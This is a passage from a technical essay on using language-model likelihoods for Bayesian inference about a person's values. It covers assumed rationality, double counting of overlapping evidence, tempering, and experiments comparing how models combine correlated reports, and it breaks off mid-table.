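Open-ended actions also cause a technical problem. Alice may do something that isn't among the six actions the model listed, so LAIP compares her action with all six and weights them by similarity. These weights can be very even. If her action has a similarity of 0.9 to one listed action and 0.3 to the other five, the close match gets only 27% of the total weight. Suppose one hypothesis gives the close match a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.10, with the rest spread evenly over the other five actions. A weighted sum then reduces the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.6. LAIP may therefore have updated less on Alice's meals than its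 likelihoods justified.

### Do models expect people to be too rational?

A likelihood supplied by a language model contains an implicit β. Liu and colleagues tested how much rationality language models assume in people, using 9,831 choice problems from a large set of psychology data. A typical problem offered $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and at least 15 people had answered each one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted what a participant would choose.

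The researchers compared the predictions with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the average payoff weighted by probability.

| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the rule nearly all the time. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely, with correlations rising from 0.57 for the smallest Llama to 0.94. Without reasoning, predictions were erratic, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the stated odds on some problems. In one extra test, GPT-4o's predictions of monkeys' choices were closer to what people had done than its predictions for people were.

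Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues took only one answer per problem. They did this because the models gave the same answer every time when reasoning step by step. The predicted share of people choosing a gamble is therefore always 0% or 100%, when the real share may be 60%. But when asked directly for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, the models still leaned toward the expected-value rule, though slightly less strongly. Following expected value is also a narrow definition of rationality. Somebody who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11 may dislike risk, and a model that treats this choice as a mistake will misjudge what the person values.

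A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Models judged how strongly each of 47 choices between groups of sweets suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets is better evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. For choices between electric shocks, which people also find harder to interpret, the correlation was 0.87.

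Agreement with people is limited evidence that the models' likelihood ratios are accurate. Earlier psychology research cited by Liu and colleagues found that people assume others choose almost perfectly rationally, even though they don't do so themselves. The models may share this error. A ranking also doesn't measure how large the ratios are. If one judge gives the most informative choice a ratio of 3 and another gives it 27, they can still put all 47 choices in the same order. GPT-4o's ranking could therefore match people's almost perfectly even if its likelihood ratios were much too large.

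The table shows the effect such an error would have in Maria's case. Her true β is 1, the prior of 0.60 is correct, and the system assumes the β in the first column. The last column is the average Brier score for many nurses like her, after the system observes one refusal or acceptance from each.

| Assumed β | Probability of refusing (family first / not) | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Posterior after a refusal | Posterior after an acceptance | Brier score |
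|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 / 0.37 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.96 / 0.04 | 27 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.231 |

In this example, overestimating β by some factor multiplies the log likelihood ratio by the same factor. With an assumed β of 3, the system gives nurses who refuse a 0.98 probability of putting family first, though only 82% of them do. It gives those who accept a probability of 0.05, though a third of them do. Its Brier score is hardly better than the 0.24 it would get by ignoring the choice and keeping the prior. With a likelihood of 0 or 1, like the Bayesian Assistant's, the score would be 0.25, which is worse than ignoring the choice. Halving β worsens the score less here than doubling it, which is a reason to err on the low side.

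The problem remains with more observations when the choices conflict. If Maria refuses three shifts and accepts two, her choices provide the same evidence as a single refusal. The correct posterior is still 0.82, and the system with a β of 3 still gives 0.98.

The gamble experiments don't show what β a model would use for overtime, and Liu and colleagues warn that results from abstract tasks may not carry over to real life. But a hospital could estimate β without knowing anybody's values by offering nurses the same shift twice. With a β of 1, a nurse gives the same answer both times with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, whichever value she holds. With a β of 3, the probability is 0.93. If 125 of 200 nurses answer consistently, the likelihood ratio of 27 implied by a β of 3 is far too high. If nearly all of them do, the result is harder to interpret, because nurses who refuse out of habit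 would be as consistent as nurses who act on their values.

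## How the same evidence gets counted twice

A correct likelihood ratio can still mislead if the probability already accounts for the information behind it. With value statements, this can happen in three ways. Two pieces of evidence may carry the same information, the model's prior may already reflect the evidence, or the current posterior may be in the model's context when it estimates the next likelihood.

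### Two reports of one refusal

Suppose the hospital's rota shows that Maria refused overtime on Friday, and a colleague then mentions the refusal. A model asked about each item separately could reasonably give both a ratio of 3. If the colleague mentions 80% of refusals and never invents one, the probability of hearing the report is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 if Maria puts family first and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 if she doesn't, so the report alone does have a ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios raises the probability that she puts family first from 0.60 to 0.93. The correct answer is 0.82, because anyone who has seen the rota learns nothing more about Maria from the colleague.

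The chain rule of probability avoids the mistake by taking the earlier evidence as given each time. For a statement S and three pieces of evidence:

P(E1, E2, E3 | S) = P(E1 | S) × P(E2 | E1, S) × P(E3 | E1, E2, S)

To get the likelihood ratio of all the evidence together, we divide this product by the same product for the case where S is false. Given that Maria refused, the colleague mentions it with probability 0.80 whatever Maria values, so the report's ratio is 1. The order doesn't matter, because if the report comes first, its ratio is 3 and the rota's is 1.

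Every request to a language model for a likelihood must therefore include the earlier evidence as well as the assumption that the statement is true or false. The number of questions stays the same, but they get harder. A ward manager might have some idea how often nurses who put family first refuse overtime, but she is unlikely to know how often the same nurses ask for shorter weeks after they have refused four shifts and changed wards. The chain rule is exact, but its result is only as accurate as these conditional estimates.

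### Evidence with a shared cause

Two pieces of evidence can also overlap when neither is a report of the other. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo, et al., 2026) derives how this happens. The ANCHOR system estimates which of two outcomes is more likely. A language model lists factors that bear on the outcomes, decides which apply, and estimates how strongly each one supports either outcome. An earlier system, BIRD, used few factors and found no match for about 12% of the test conditions. Adding factors fills such gaps, but many of the new factors reflect the same underlying fact.

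Suppose Maria refuses overtime and asks to come off the Saturday rota. Both may follow from a decision to work less. The probability that she has made this decision is 0.80 if she puts family first and 0.20 if she doesn't, since exhaustion can also lead to it. The probability of each action is 0.90 if she has made the decision and 0.10 if she hasn't.

| | If she puts family first | If she doesn't | Ratio | Posterior |
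|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 0.81 |
| Both actions, correct | 0.65 | 0.17 | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Both actions, treated as independent | 0.55 | 0.07 | 8.1 | 0.92 |

In ANCHOR's derivation, the correct joint probability exceeds the product of the separate ones by their covariance:

covariance = β(1 − β)(2θ_a − 1)(2θ_b − 1)

Here β is the probability of the shared cause, and θ_a and θ_b are the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence when the cause is present (when it is absent, they are 1 − θ_a and 1 − θ_b). The covariance is positive whenever both θs are above one half. For Maria it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.10, whichever value she holds. If her two actions were independent, their joint probability would be 0.55 under one value and 0.07 under the other. Adding the covariance raises 0.55 by less than a fifth but more than doubles 0.07, so treating the actions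 as independent inflates the likelihood ratio.

However many such actions Maria takes, they can at most prove that she has decided to work less. That decision has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4, so the posterior cannot exceed 0.86. A program that treats ten such actions as independent will instead report a probability of 0.99998. In an earlier example, the habit of refusing short-notice requests set a similar limit of 0.75.

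ANCHOR handles this by asking the language model to sort the factors into groups and name a hidden cause L for each group. The likelihood of the evidence in one group is then:

P(L | S) × (product of the P(E | L)) + P(not L | S) × (product of the P(E | not L))

The system multiplies these results across the groups, assuming the groups are independent given the statement. It then averages the answer with one that treats every factor as independent.

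Qiu, Luo and colleagues tested the grouped and independent calculations on cases where people had judged which of two conditions gives an outcome more support. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the grouped calculation had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.557, compared with 0.506 for the independent one. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the grouped calculation scored lower, at 0.479 compared with 0.558. Averaging the two worked best for both models. But this test depends on the order of the probabilities, and double counting can make a probability far too high without changing the order, so the scores are little evidence of how much overconfidence the groups remove. A language model can also miss a shared cause, and its groups would then still count the overlapping evidence twice.

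### How many reports are three reports worth?

Sometimes nobody can name the shared cause, but the strength of the link between the reports can be estimated. Suppose each of k reports has a normally distributed error, all the errors have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors, so the reports are worth

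k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler.

Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3/2 = 1.5 independent reports. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, together they have a ratio of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, and raise the probability that Maria puts family first from 0.60 to about 0.89. Multiplying all three ratios would raise it to 0.98. With this correlation, a thousand agreeing reports would count as slightly less than two independent ones.

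The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculate exact figures, without using a language model, for a hypothetical case where two sources each produce three reports about a hidden fact. Each source is either right or wrong about the fact, and each of its reports may misstate what the source believes. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between reports from the same source varies. The table shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports from one source. The last three columns show the mean squared distance from the correct posterior for three simple rules.

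| Correlation | Exact worth | Worth by the formula | Error: count every report | Error: keep each source's first report | Error: one majority vote per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Counting each source once is a common remedy, and it is exact when the later reports are copies of the first. When the reports are less than fully correlated, it discards evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, keeping only the first report does more harm than counting every report. Taking a majority vote within each source works better than keeping the first report. When a source's reports split two to one, the minority report cancels one of the other two, so together they are worth exactly one report for the majority side. In such a split,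 keeping the first report selects the minority report a third of the time.

The same construction applies to Maria. If three colleagues say that she puts family first, each is right 75% of the time, and the correlation ρ is 0.5, their reports count as about 1.35 independent ones. The posterior is then 0.87, a little below the 0.89 from the formula. The larger difficulty is estimating ρ, which measures how often the colleagues are wrong together, because this requires cases in which somebody knows the truth.

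### A model that assumes independence and admits the risk

Some researchers assume independence even though they know it is false. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly the evidence favours consciousness in chatbots, chickens and people. Experts judge whether a system has each of 206 observable properties, called indicators. The indicators are evidence about broader features, such as attention or self-modelling, and how those features bear on consciousness depends on the theory. The model assumes that indicators of the same feature are independent given whether the system has that feature, and that features are independent given whether the system is conscious.

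Shiller and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because many indicators reflect capabilities with a common cause, and they warn that it risks double counting. They borrow Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. They add that he would learn more from two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report than from the second copy, but less than from two independent papers.

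The possible error depends on how many features overlap. In their model, a feature that has moderate support and is moderately rare in systems without consciousness has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Three such features would raise the starting probability of 1/6 to 0.73 if they were independent, but only to 0.32 if all three reflected a single capability. Double counting also exaggerates evidence against consciousness.

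Shiller and colleagues point out that double counting is partly limited because many indicators affect the result only through a shared intermediate property. Together, those indicators can at most establish that property, just as Maria's actions could only establish her decision to work less. This doesn't help when the features themselves overlap. Some theories also hold that certain features count as evidence only in combination, which multiplying separate ratios can't represent. Shiller and colleagues kept the independence assumption because it makes the model easier to compute, and because likelihoods for correlated properties are hard to specify and add parameters that could lead to overfitting.

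They make another independence assumption, which they think errs in the opposite direction. When experts are unsure whether a system has certain indicators, the program randomly marks each one present or absent in each run, independently of the others. If two indicators have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 of being present, both are absent in 2% of runs. If the two were as closely linked as these probabilities allow, both would be absent in 10% of runs. The program therefore produces too few runs in which related indicators are all present or all absent. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel the double counting.

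### Evidence already in the prior

A language model's prior comes from text, and that text may include the evidence somebody later uses to update the prior. Suppose a published survey found that 62 of 100 nurses put family first, and the model's prior for the share of nurses who do so is Beta(62, 38), learned entirely from that survey. Updating this prior on the same survey gives Beta(124, 76). The mean stays at 0.62, but the standard deviation falls from 0.048 to 0.034, as if the survey had covered 200 nurses.

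The estimate alone doesn't reveal the error until new data arrive. If a second survey finds that 45 of 100 nurses put family first, the share should fall to 107/200, or 0.54. With the double-counted prior, it falls only to 169/300, or 0.56.

When a statement is about one person, counting evidence twice changes the probability itself. Maria's refusals are probably not in any training data, but a politician's interviews may be. Suppose one interview has a likelihood ratio of 3 and has already raised the model's prior from 0.60 to 0.82. Using the interview as evidence will then raise the probability again, to 0.93.

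Telling the model to ignore the survey may not remove the survey's influence on the prior. Training on the survey changes the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned about nurses, so the model can't leave it out like a separate entry. News stories and later research may also have repeated the 62% without naming its source. To follow the instruction, the model would have to estimate the prior it would have given if it had never been trained on any of this text. It might return 0.62 again, or it might move toward 0.50 because that looks neutral. Neither answer shows what the prior would have been without the survey. Naming the survey in the prompt may even make the model more likely to recall its result.

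Someone who knew exactly how much the survey contributed to the prior could remove that contribution. In the politician's case, dividing the prior odds of 4.5 by the interview's ratio of 3 restores the original 1.5. But the contribution is usually unknown, and dividing by the full ratio when the model absorbed only part of the interview would undercount the interview.

Tests for memorised data can give some warning of double counting. Capstick and colleagues applied two such tests, from Bordt and colleagues, to the datasets they used for AutoElicit. They regard memorisation of public datasets as substantial, and criticise an earlier method that builds a prior from examples generated by a language model, because on a public dataset the model may reproduce the real data. The same concern applies to AutoElicit's results on four well-known medical datasets, where the priors may already reflect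 some of the data used to update them.

A simple way to test whether a model was trained on a survey's results is to ask it for percentages that would be hard to guess, such as the share of nurses aged 50 to 59 who answered "don't know". Accurate answers would suggest that the training data included the survey's tables. Wrong answers would be less informative, because the model could still have learned the main finding from a headline.

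Checking how well the prior fits the data won't expose the problem. Capstick and colleagues suggest choosing between priors by the Bayes factor, which compares how probable each one makes the observed data. Beta(62, 38) makes a result of exactly 62 out of 100 about six times as probable as a flat prior does. If the model learned its prior from that survey, the Bayes factor favors the prior for matching the data it came from. Mixing a model's prior with a weaker one according to how well each fits the data has the same problem.

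The safest approach is to update on evidence that can't be in the model's training data, such as the hospital's unpublished survey or one carried out after training ended. If only the published survey is available, an analyst can start from a flat prior and count the survey once. This gives up any other information about nurses that the model learned in training, which may be a small loss if the survey is good.

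### A posterior left in the prompt

The third way to count evidence twice is to include the current probability in the prompt for the next update. Suppose the probability that Maria puts family first is 0.82 after one refusal, and a program gives the model this figure as background when asking about a second refusal. Each likelihood assumes either that the statement is true or that it is false, so the current probability should not affect it. But the figure may still influence the model's answer, and the first refusal would then be counted again.

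The error is easiest to calculate when the model gives the probability of the statement after the second refusal instead of that refusal's likelihood ratio. Starting from 0.82, the correct probability is 0.93, or odds of 13.5. If the program treats 13.5 as the likelihood ratio and multiplies it by the current odds of 4.5, it gets odds of about 61, or a probability of 0.98, because it has counted the prior and the first refusal twice. If it makes the same mistake with a third refusal, the probability becomes 0.9999, when the correct figure is 0.98.

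ANCHOR has a milder version of this risk. It prompts the model for the probability of an outcome given one factor, then uses the answer as a likelihood. Qiu, Luo and colleagues show that this substitution is exact if the two outcomes have equal prior probability and each factor's probabilities under the two outcomes sum to 1. If the model's answers instead reflect a prior of 0.60, each one includes the prior odds of 1.5. Five factors would then multiply the final odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, without any evidence for the increase.

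A stated posterior could also have the opposite effect. A model given "82% likely to put family first" might assign too high a probability to Maria refusing, even when told to assume that she doesn't put family first. If that likelihood rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the likelihood ratio for the second refusal falls from 3 to 1.5. Experiments would be needed to measure how often models make either mistake. Kim and Kang found that the text before a fixed answer can greatly change the answer's score, which gives some reason to expect that a stated posterior would have an effect.

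Keeping the probabilities in a separate program, as Papamarkou and colleagues propose, makes it easy to leave the posterior out of the prompt. They also claim as an advantage that the program can store its current beliefs instead of the full history, but applying the chain rule requires the history. A stored probability of 0.82 doesn't show that Friday's refusal has already been counted. When the colleague mentions that refusal a week later, the program will treat the report as new evidence. The program should therefore keep a list of the evidence it has used and show the model that list without the probability.

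A model's own notes need the same care. An assistant might write "Maria puts family first" in its records after one refusal, then find the note a month later and count it as separate evidence. Shao and colleagues list repeated counting of evidence through memory, retrieval and messages between models as a problem for later work.

### Tempering

When nobody can trace the overlap, a program can weaken all the evidence. Tempering multiplies each log likelihood ratio by a factor α below 1 and leaves the prior alone:

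log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

This is the same as raising each ratio to the power α, as the reliability weight in Papamarkou and colleagues' controller does. They also suggest letting a person decide when the posterior looks fragile.

Tempering gives the exact answer in some cases. For k reports with equally correlated normal errors, the correct α is 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], whether the reports agree or conflict. For k copies of the same report, it is 1/k. For Friday's refusal and the colleague's report of it, α = 0.5 reduces the combined ratio from 9 back to 3, and the posterior is 0.82.

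Applying the same factor to two independent refusals still gives 0.82, but the correct answer is now 0.93, so the equivalent of one whole refusal has been lost. Most collections of evidence contain both duplicated and independent items. Suppose the program has Friday's refusal, the colleague's report of it, and Maria's move to a job with a shorter commute. The move is independent of the refusal and has a likelihood ratio of 2. The correct posterior is 0.90. Counting everything in full gives 0.96, and tempering everything by 0.5 gives 0.86. A factor of 0.62 would give the correct posterior, but only for this set of evidence.

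When reports are yes-or-no, the right factor also depends on whether they agree. For the three colleagues with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.45 when all three agree. When they split two to one, ordinary multiplication gives exactly the right result, so the factor is 1.

A hospital could choose the α that makes its past posteriors best calibrated, but that value may not measure overlap. If the model assumes that people choose twice as consistently as they do, every log likelihood ratio is twice its proper size, and α = 0.5 will correct that too. Cases with only one piece of evidence can help distinguish overlap from oversized ratios. A single item can overlap only with the prior, so if these cases also need tempering, the ratios themselves are probably too large.

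Tempering suits the other two kinds of double counting less well. The correct factor is 0 for a survey that the prior already contains in full, and 1 for fresh evidence about the same nurses. If the program leaves a posterior in the prompt, the correct factor changes at every step. In the example above, the program needs α = 0.42 to turn the model's 13.5 back into a ratio of 3. At the next refusal, the model would return 40.5 and the correct factor would be 0.30. Deleting the posterior from the prompt is simpler and loses no evidence.

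## Experiments on double counting and its remedies

Two experiments from 2026 tested how language models combine overlapping evidence, one using artificial reports about a hidden fact and the other using forecasting questions. They show whether models count evidence twice when nobody intervenes, and whether the usual remedies help. Neither experiment concerned values, so they can't show whether a model gives the right weight to Maria's refusals.

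### Six reports from two sources

Shao and colleagues turned their hypothetical example of two sources with three reports each into 2,976 cases for language models. The hidden fact was either 0 or 1, with a prior of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and each report again had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, with 744 cases at each level. The prompt included all these numbers and the source of each report, so a program could calculate the correct posterior from the same information the model had.

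Each model answered every case under four prompts:

- The raw prompt listed the six reports in order of arrival.
- The grouped prompt put the same reports under a heading for each source.
- The count-once prompt told the model to use only each source's earliest report and ignore the others, which stayed on the page.
- The last prompt added a note that a copy or rewording adds no information, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting different reports from one source.

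Suppose the prior is 0.50 and all six reports give the fact as 1. The correct posterior falls from 0.98 at a correlation of 0 to 0.89 at 0.3, 0.83 at 0.6 and 0.78 at 1. Counting each source once gives 0.78 at every correlation.

The table shows the results for the count-once prompt. Error is the mean squared distance from the correct posterior, and an answer counts as following the rule if it is within 0.001 of the value the rule gives.

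| Model | Followed the rule (of 744, correlation 0) | Error with raw prompt (correlation 0) | Error with count-once prompt (correlation 0) | Change in error (correlation 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 | −0.003 |

Opus and Sol followed the rule perfectly and became less accurate. With the raw prompt, their answers had been within 0.001 of the correct posterior in all but three of their 5,952 cases, so a cruder rule could hardly improve them. Their new error was the rule's own error, which is about a third of the Brier score of 0.133 that even the correct posterior would get in these cases.

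Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. It treated three such reports as worth about 3.9 independent reports at a correlation of 0, when the correct figure was 3. It also overcounted at correlations of 0.3 (2.6 instead of 1.7), 0.6 (2.2 instead of 1.3) and 1 (2.9 instead of 1). Haiku followed the rule about equally often at correlations of 0 and 1, in 727 and 729 cases, but the rule raised its error by 0.030 at 0 and lowered it by 0.030 at 1. The rule started to help somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

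Luna had the opposite fault. With the raw prompt, it repeated the prior in more than half its answers. It matched the rule in 165 cases, but in 164 of them the rule's answer was the prior, so repeating the prior was enough to match it. In the 415 cases where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna matched it only once. The instruction made Luna repeat the prior less often, which reduced its error by 0.014.

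The effect of the instruction can be split into three parts:

error with the instruction = rule's error + mean squared distance from the rule + 2 × mean of [(answer − rule's answer) × (rule's answer − correct posterior)]

For Luna, this is 0.044 + 0.034 − 0.013 = 0.065. The last term is negative because Luna's departures from the rule tended to move its posterior toward the correct one. A model that follows the rule exactly has only the rule's error, which is an improvement only if its error was larger before.

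These comparisons were descriptive. Shao and colleagues had preregistered two main tests, both on averages over the four models. One tested whether the weights that models gave to unanimous and divided sources changed with the correlation, as they should. On the measure used, a model that ignores the correlation scores 0 and the correct posterior scores 0.428. The average was clearly above zero, at 0.259 (95% interval 0.182 to 0.337), but it combines very different results. Opus and Sol each scored 0.431, which is consistent with using the correlation correctly, while the intervals for Haiku and Luna included zero, so those two may not have used it at all.

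The other main test measured whether grouping the reports helped more at full dependence than at none. It found no difference (0.0004, with an interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031). A preregistered secondary test made the same comparison for the count-once instruction, and the average benefit was 0.034 higher at full dependence.

The prompt gave Opus and Sol the correlation, which no one assessing Maria would know. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues replaced it with a verbal description of the dependence, at one of four levels. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information posterior in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when they had the numbers. These misses aren't reasoning errors, because the answer depends on the withheld numbers. But they mean that near-perfect arithmetic offers little reassurance when nobody has measured how much the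 evidence overlaps.

### Copies, rewordings and shared origins

Models seem more prone to double counting when they read ordinary text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each model saw one news report of a claim, three identical copies from different outlets, or three differently worded reports, and judged whether the claim was true. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

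| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies should not affect whether a model accepts a claim, but they had a large effect on the two smaller models. Llama seems to have been counting outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same one. More copies did not always raise acceptance rates, which fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 with ten copies.

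Copies of a claim influenced Gemini 2.5 Pro less (its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant), but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A new wording is weak evidence of a new source, because three colleagues may each describe Maria's Friday refusal in their own words after hearing about it from the same person.

The note about a single source seems to have fixed Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes but made it overcorrect. Three copies of a report provide only as much evidence as one, yet the model accepted 64% of the claims with a single report and none with three copies and the note. When Metales and colleagues also allowed the answer "unsure", the model gave it for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with a single report, so some of the overcorrection came from forcing a choice between true and false. All four models are now old, and newer ones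 may handle such notes better.

*Copies or Sources?*, a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues, found similar over-discounting. Shao and colleagues report its finding that statements about sources can reduce the effect of non-copied documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds. This is much smaller than the 1.10 that a refusal adds for Maria, but it would add up over many items.

A model can also correctly identify that two reports share an origin and still count both as independent evidence. In medicine, one clinical trial often leads to several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a paper from a trial of a migraine drug, then either a later analysis of the same trial or a paper from a separate trial. The model was right ten times out of ten when asked which of the two was independent of the first paper. In separate calls that asked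 it to combine the evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration five times out of five. The same thing happened with papers on asthma and kidney disease.

Labelling the papers by trial and telling the model to combine evidence trial by trial removed this error. On two further topics, the error rate fell from four answers in five to none, and GPT-5.5 still counted the evidence from the separate trial. These results rest on five topics, because repeated calls with the same text show only how stable an answer is. The error was also in a label rather than a probability, so the results don't show how far the extra paper would have moved a posterior.

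Models differ widely in how much their choices depend on whether sources are independent. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed, and changed one feature at a time. In the most tightly controlled scenarios, changing whether reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. Larger shifts are not necessarily better, because these scenarios had no correct answer. GPT-6 Sol also reversed its choice every time the two sources' track records were swapped, which may have left little room for independence to affect its choices.

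### Explicit updating on forecasting questions

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared explicit use of Bayes' rule with letting a model revise its own probability. His forecasting system searches the web for evidence on a yes-or-no question. After each search, the language model updates a written summary of the evidence and states a new probability. For the explicit version, Murphy took the same search results and had a program calculate the posterior by Bayes' rule with a tempering factor α. The evidence from search t entered as:

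log likelihood ratio = log [(r_t(yes) + 0.5) / (r_t(no) + 0.5)]

Here r_t(yes) is a score from 0 to 10 for how typical the results of search t would look if the answer turned out to be yes, and r_t(no) is the corresponding score for no. Gemini 3 Flash gave the two scores in separate calls. The added 0.5 prevents a score of zero from producing an infinite ratio, so the largest possible ratio is 10.5/0.5, or 21.

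If a model gave Maria's refusal scores of 7 and 2, the ratio would be 7.5/2.5, or 3. With α = 0.35, this shrinks to 1.47, and the probability that she puts family first rises from 0.60 to only 0.69. The scale is very coarse for evidence that is unlikely under both hypotheses. For example, perhaps 3% of nurses who put family first would turn down a promotion, compared with 1% of other nurses. If Maria turned one down, a model might score both cases 0, which would make the ratio 1 instead of 3.

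Murphy tried several versions that varied the information given to the model for scoring. All but the simplest included the search query. Some also included the earlier search results, as the chain rule requires, or the written summary from the previous step. He removed the probability from that summary so that the current posterior wouldn't affect the likelihoods. Some versions replaced each set of search results, which averaged about 7,600 characters, with a digest of about 800.

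The table gives scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 0.50 scores 50. The best α for each version is in brackets.

| What the model saw besides the new results | Full search results | Digests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.11 (0.05) | – |
| Query | 63.13 (0.05) | – |
| Query and summary | 64.93 (0.35) | 65.13 (0.35) |
| Query and earlier results | 63.08 (0.00) | 65.18 (0.20) |
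| Query, summary and earlier results | 64.29 (0.20) | 65.73 (0.35) |

The prior alone scored 63.08, and the model's direct updates scored 70.38. These correspond to ordinary Brier scores of 0.136 and 0.088, where lower is better. The best explicit version had a Brier score of 0.117, so it achieved about 40% of the improvement that direct updating did.

Even this may be too generous, because Murphy chose each α on the same 80 questions he used for scoring. Since α could be zero, no version could do worse than the prior, and one with useless likelihoods could still score slightly better by luck. Murphy describes the results as exploratory.

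Without earlier evidence or a summary, the best α was 0.05, which shrinks a ratio of 3 to 1.06 and so discards nearly all of the model's evidence. With the full text of earlier results, the best α was zero. Conditioning on history is correct in theory, but here it helped only when the history was short enough, perhaps because long texts obscured what was new. The written summary also seemed to help. Removing it from the best version, with α fixed at 0.35, raised the Brier score by 0.006, but the interval, from −0.012 to 0.029, includes zero.

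One of Murphy's examples suggests why direct updating did better. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the model held its estimate at 0.65 for several steps, then lowered it to 0.28 when it submitted its forecast, without a new search. It had put together two things it already knew, that the page looked old and that the site used static maps somebody would have to edit by hand. A program that adds one term per search has no way to make that revision. (The site did not make the change in time, but four other runs missed the point, and the average forecast was 0.57.)

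This result conflicts with experiments by Arcanjo and colleagues, in which explicit updating predicted people's choices at least as well as asking the model directly, and sometimes much better. The difference may arise because Arcanjo and colleagues calculated likelihoods with a formula designed for choices between options, while Murphy used typicality scores for whole pages of search results. Maria's choice between two shifts is more like the choices the formula was designed for, while an interview with her is more like the search results.

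### How the wording of the question matters

Murphy also tried asking for the log likelihood ratio directly, in one call. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, and this approach did worse in every comparison. A wrong sign is particularly harmful because tempering can't correct it. If the model gives Maria's refusal a ratio of 1/3 instead of 3, the probability that she puts family first falls from 0.60 to 0.33. With tempering at α = 0.35, it still falls to 0.51.

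Murphy suggests that typicality is a more natural judgement for a language model than a probability, and that separate calls prevent the model from deciding which outcome it favours and dividing its scores accordingly. The comparison changed both the quantity requested and the number of calls, so it doesn't show which mattered more. For value statements, it would be worth asking the model, in separate calls, how many of 100 nurses would refuse if they put family first and how many would refuse if they did not. Murphy did not report results for this third wording.

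Instructions about the answer's format can also affect accuracy. When Shao and colleagues told Haiku not to show its reasoning, its average answer shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the correct posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The new run also took place at a different time, but the shorter answers probably caused the drop. A prompt that asks for "only a number" may therefore save money but make the answer less accurate.

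The wording of the evidence affected the strongest models much less. In 240 cases, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a new one, or with an exact copy or a paraphrase of an earlier one. Opus and Sol gave a new report exactly the correct weight and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. However, the prompt gave the origin of every report, while the news articles did not.

### Choosing between the remedies

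Suppose the rota shows that Maria refused three shifts in three different months, and each refusal is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If a colleague then mentions one of these refusals, the remark adds no new evidence, so the correct odds are 1.5 × 3³ = 40.5.

| Method | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
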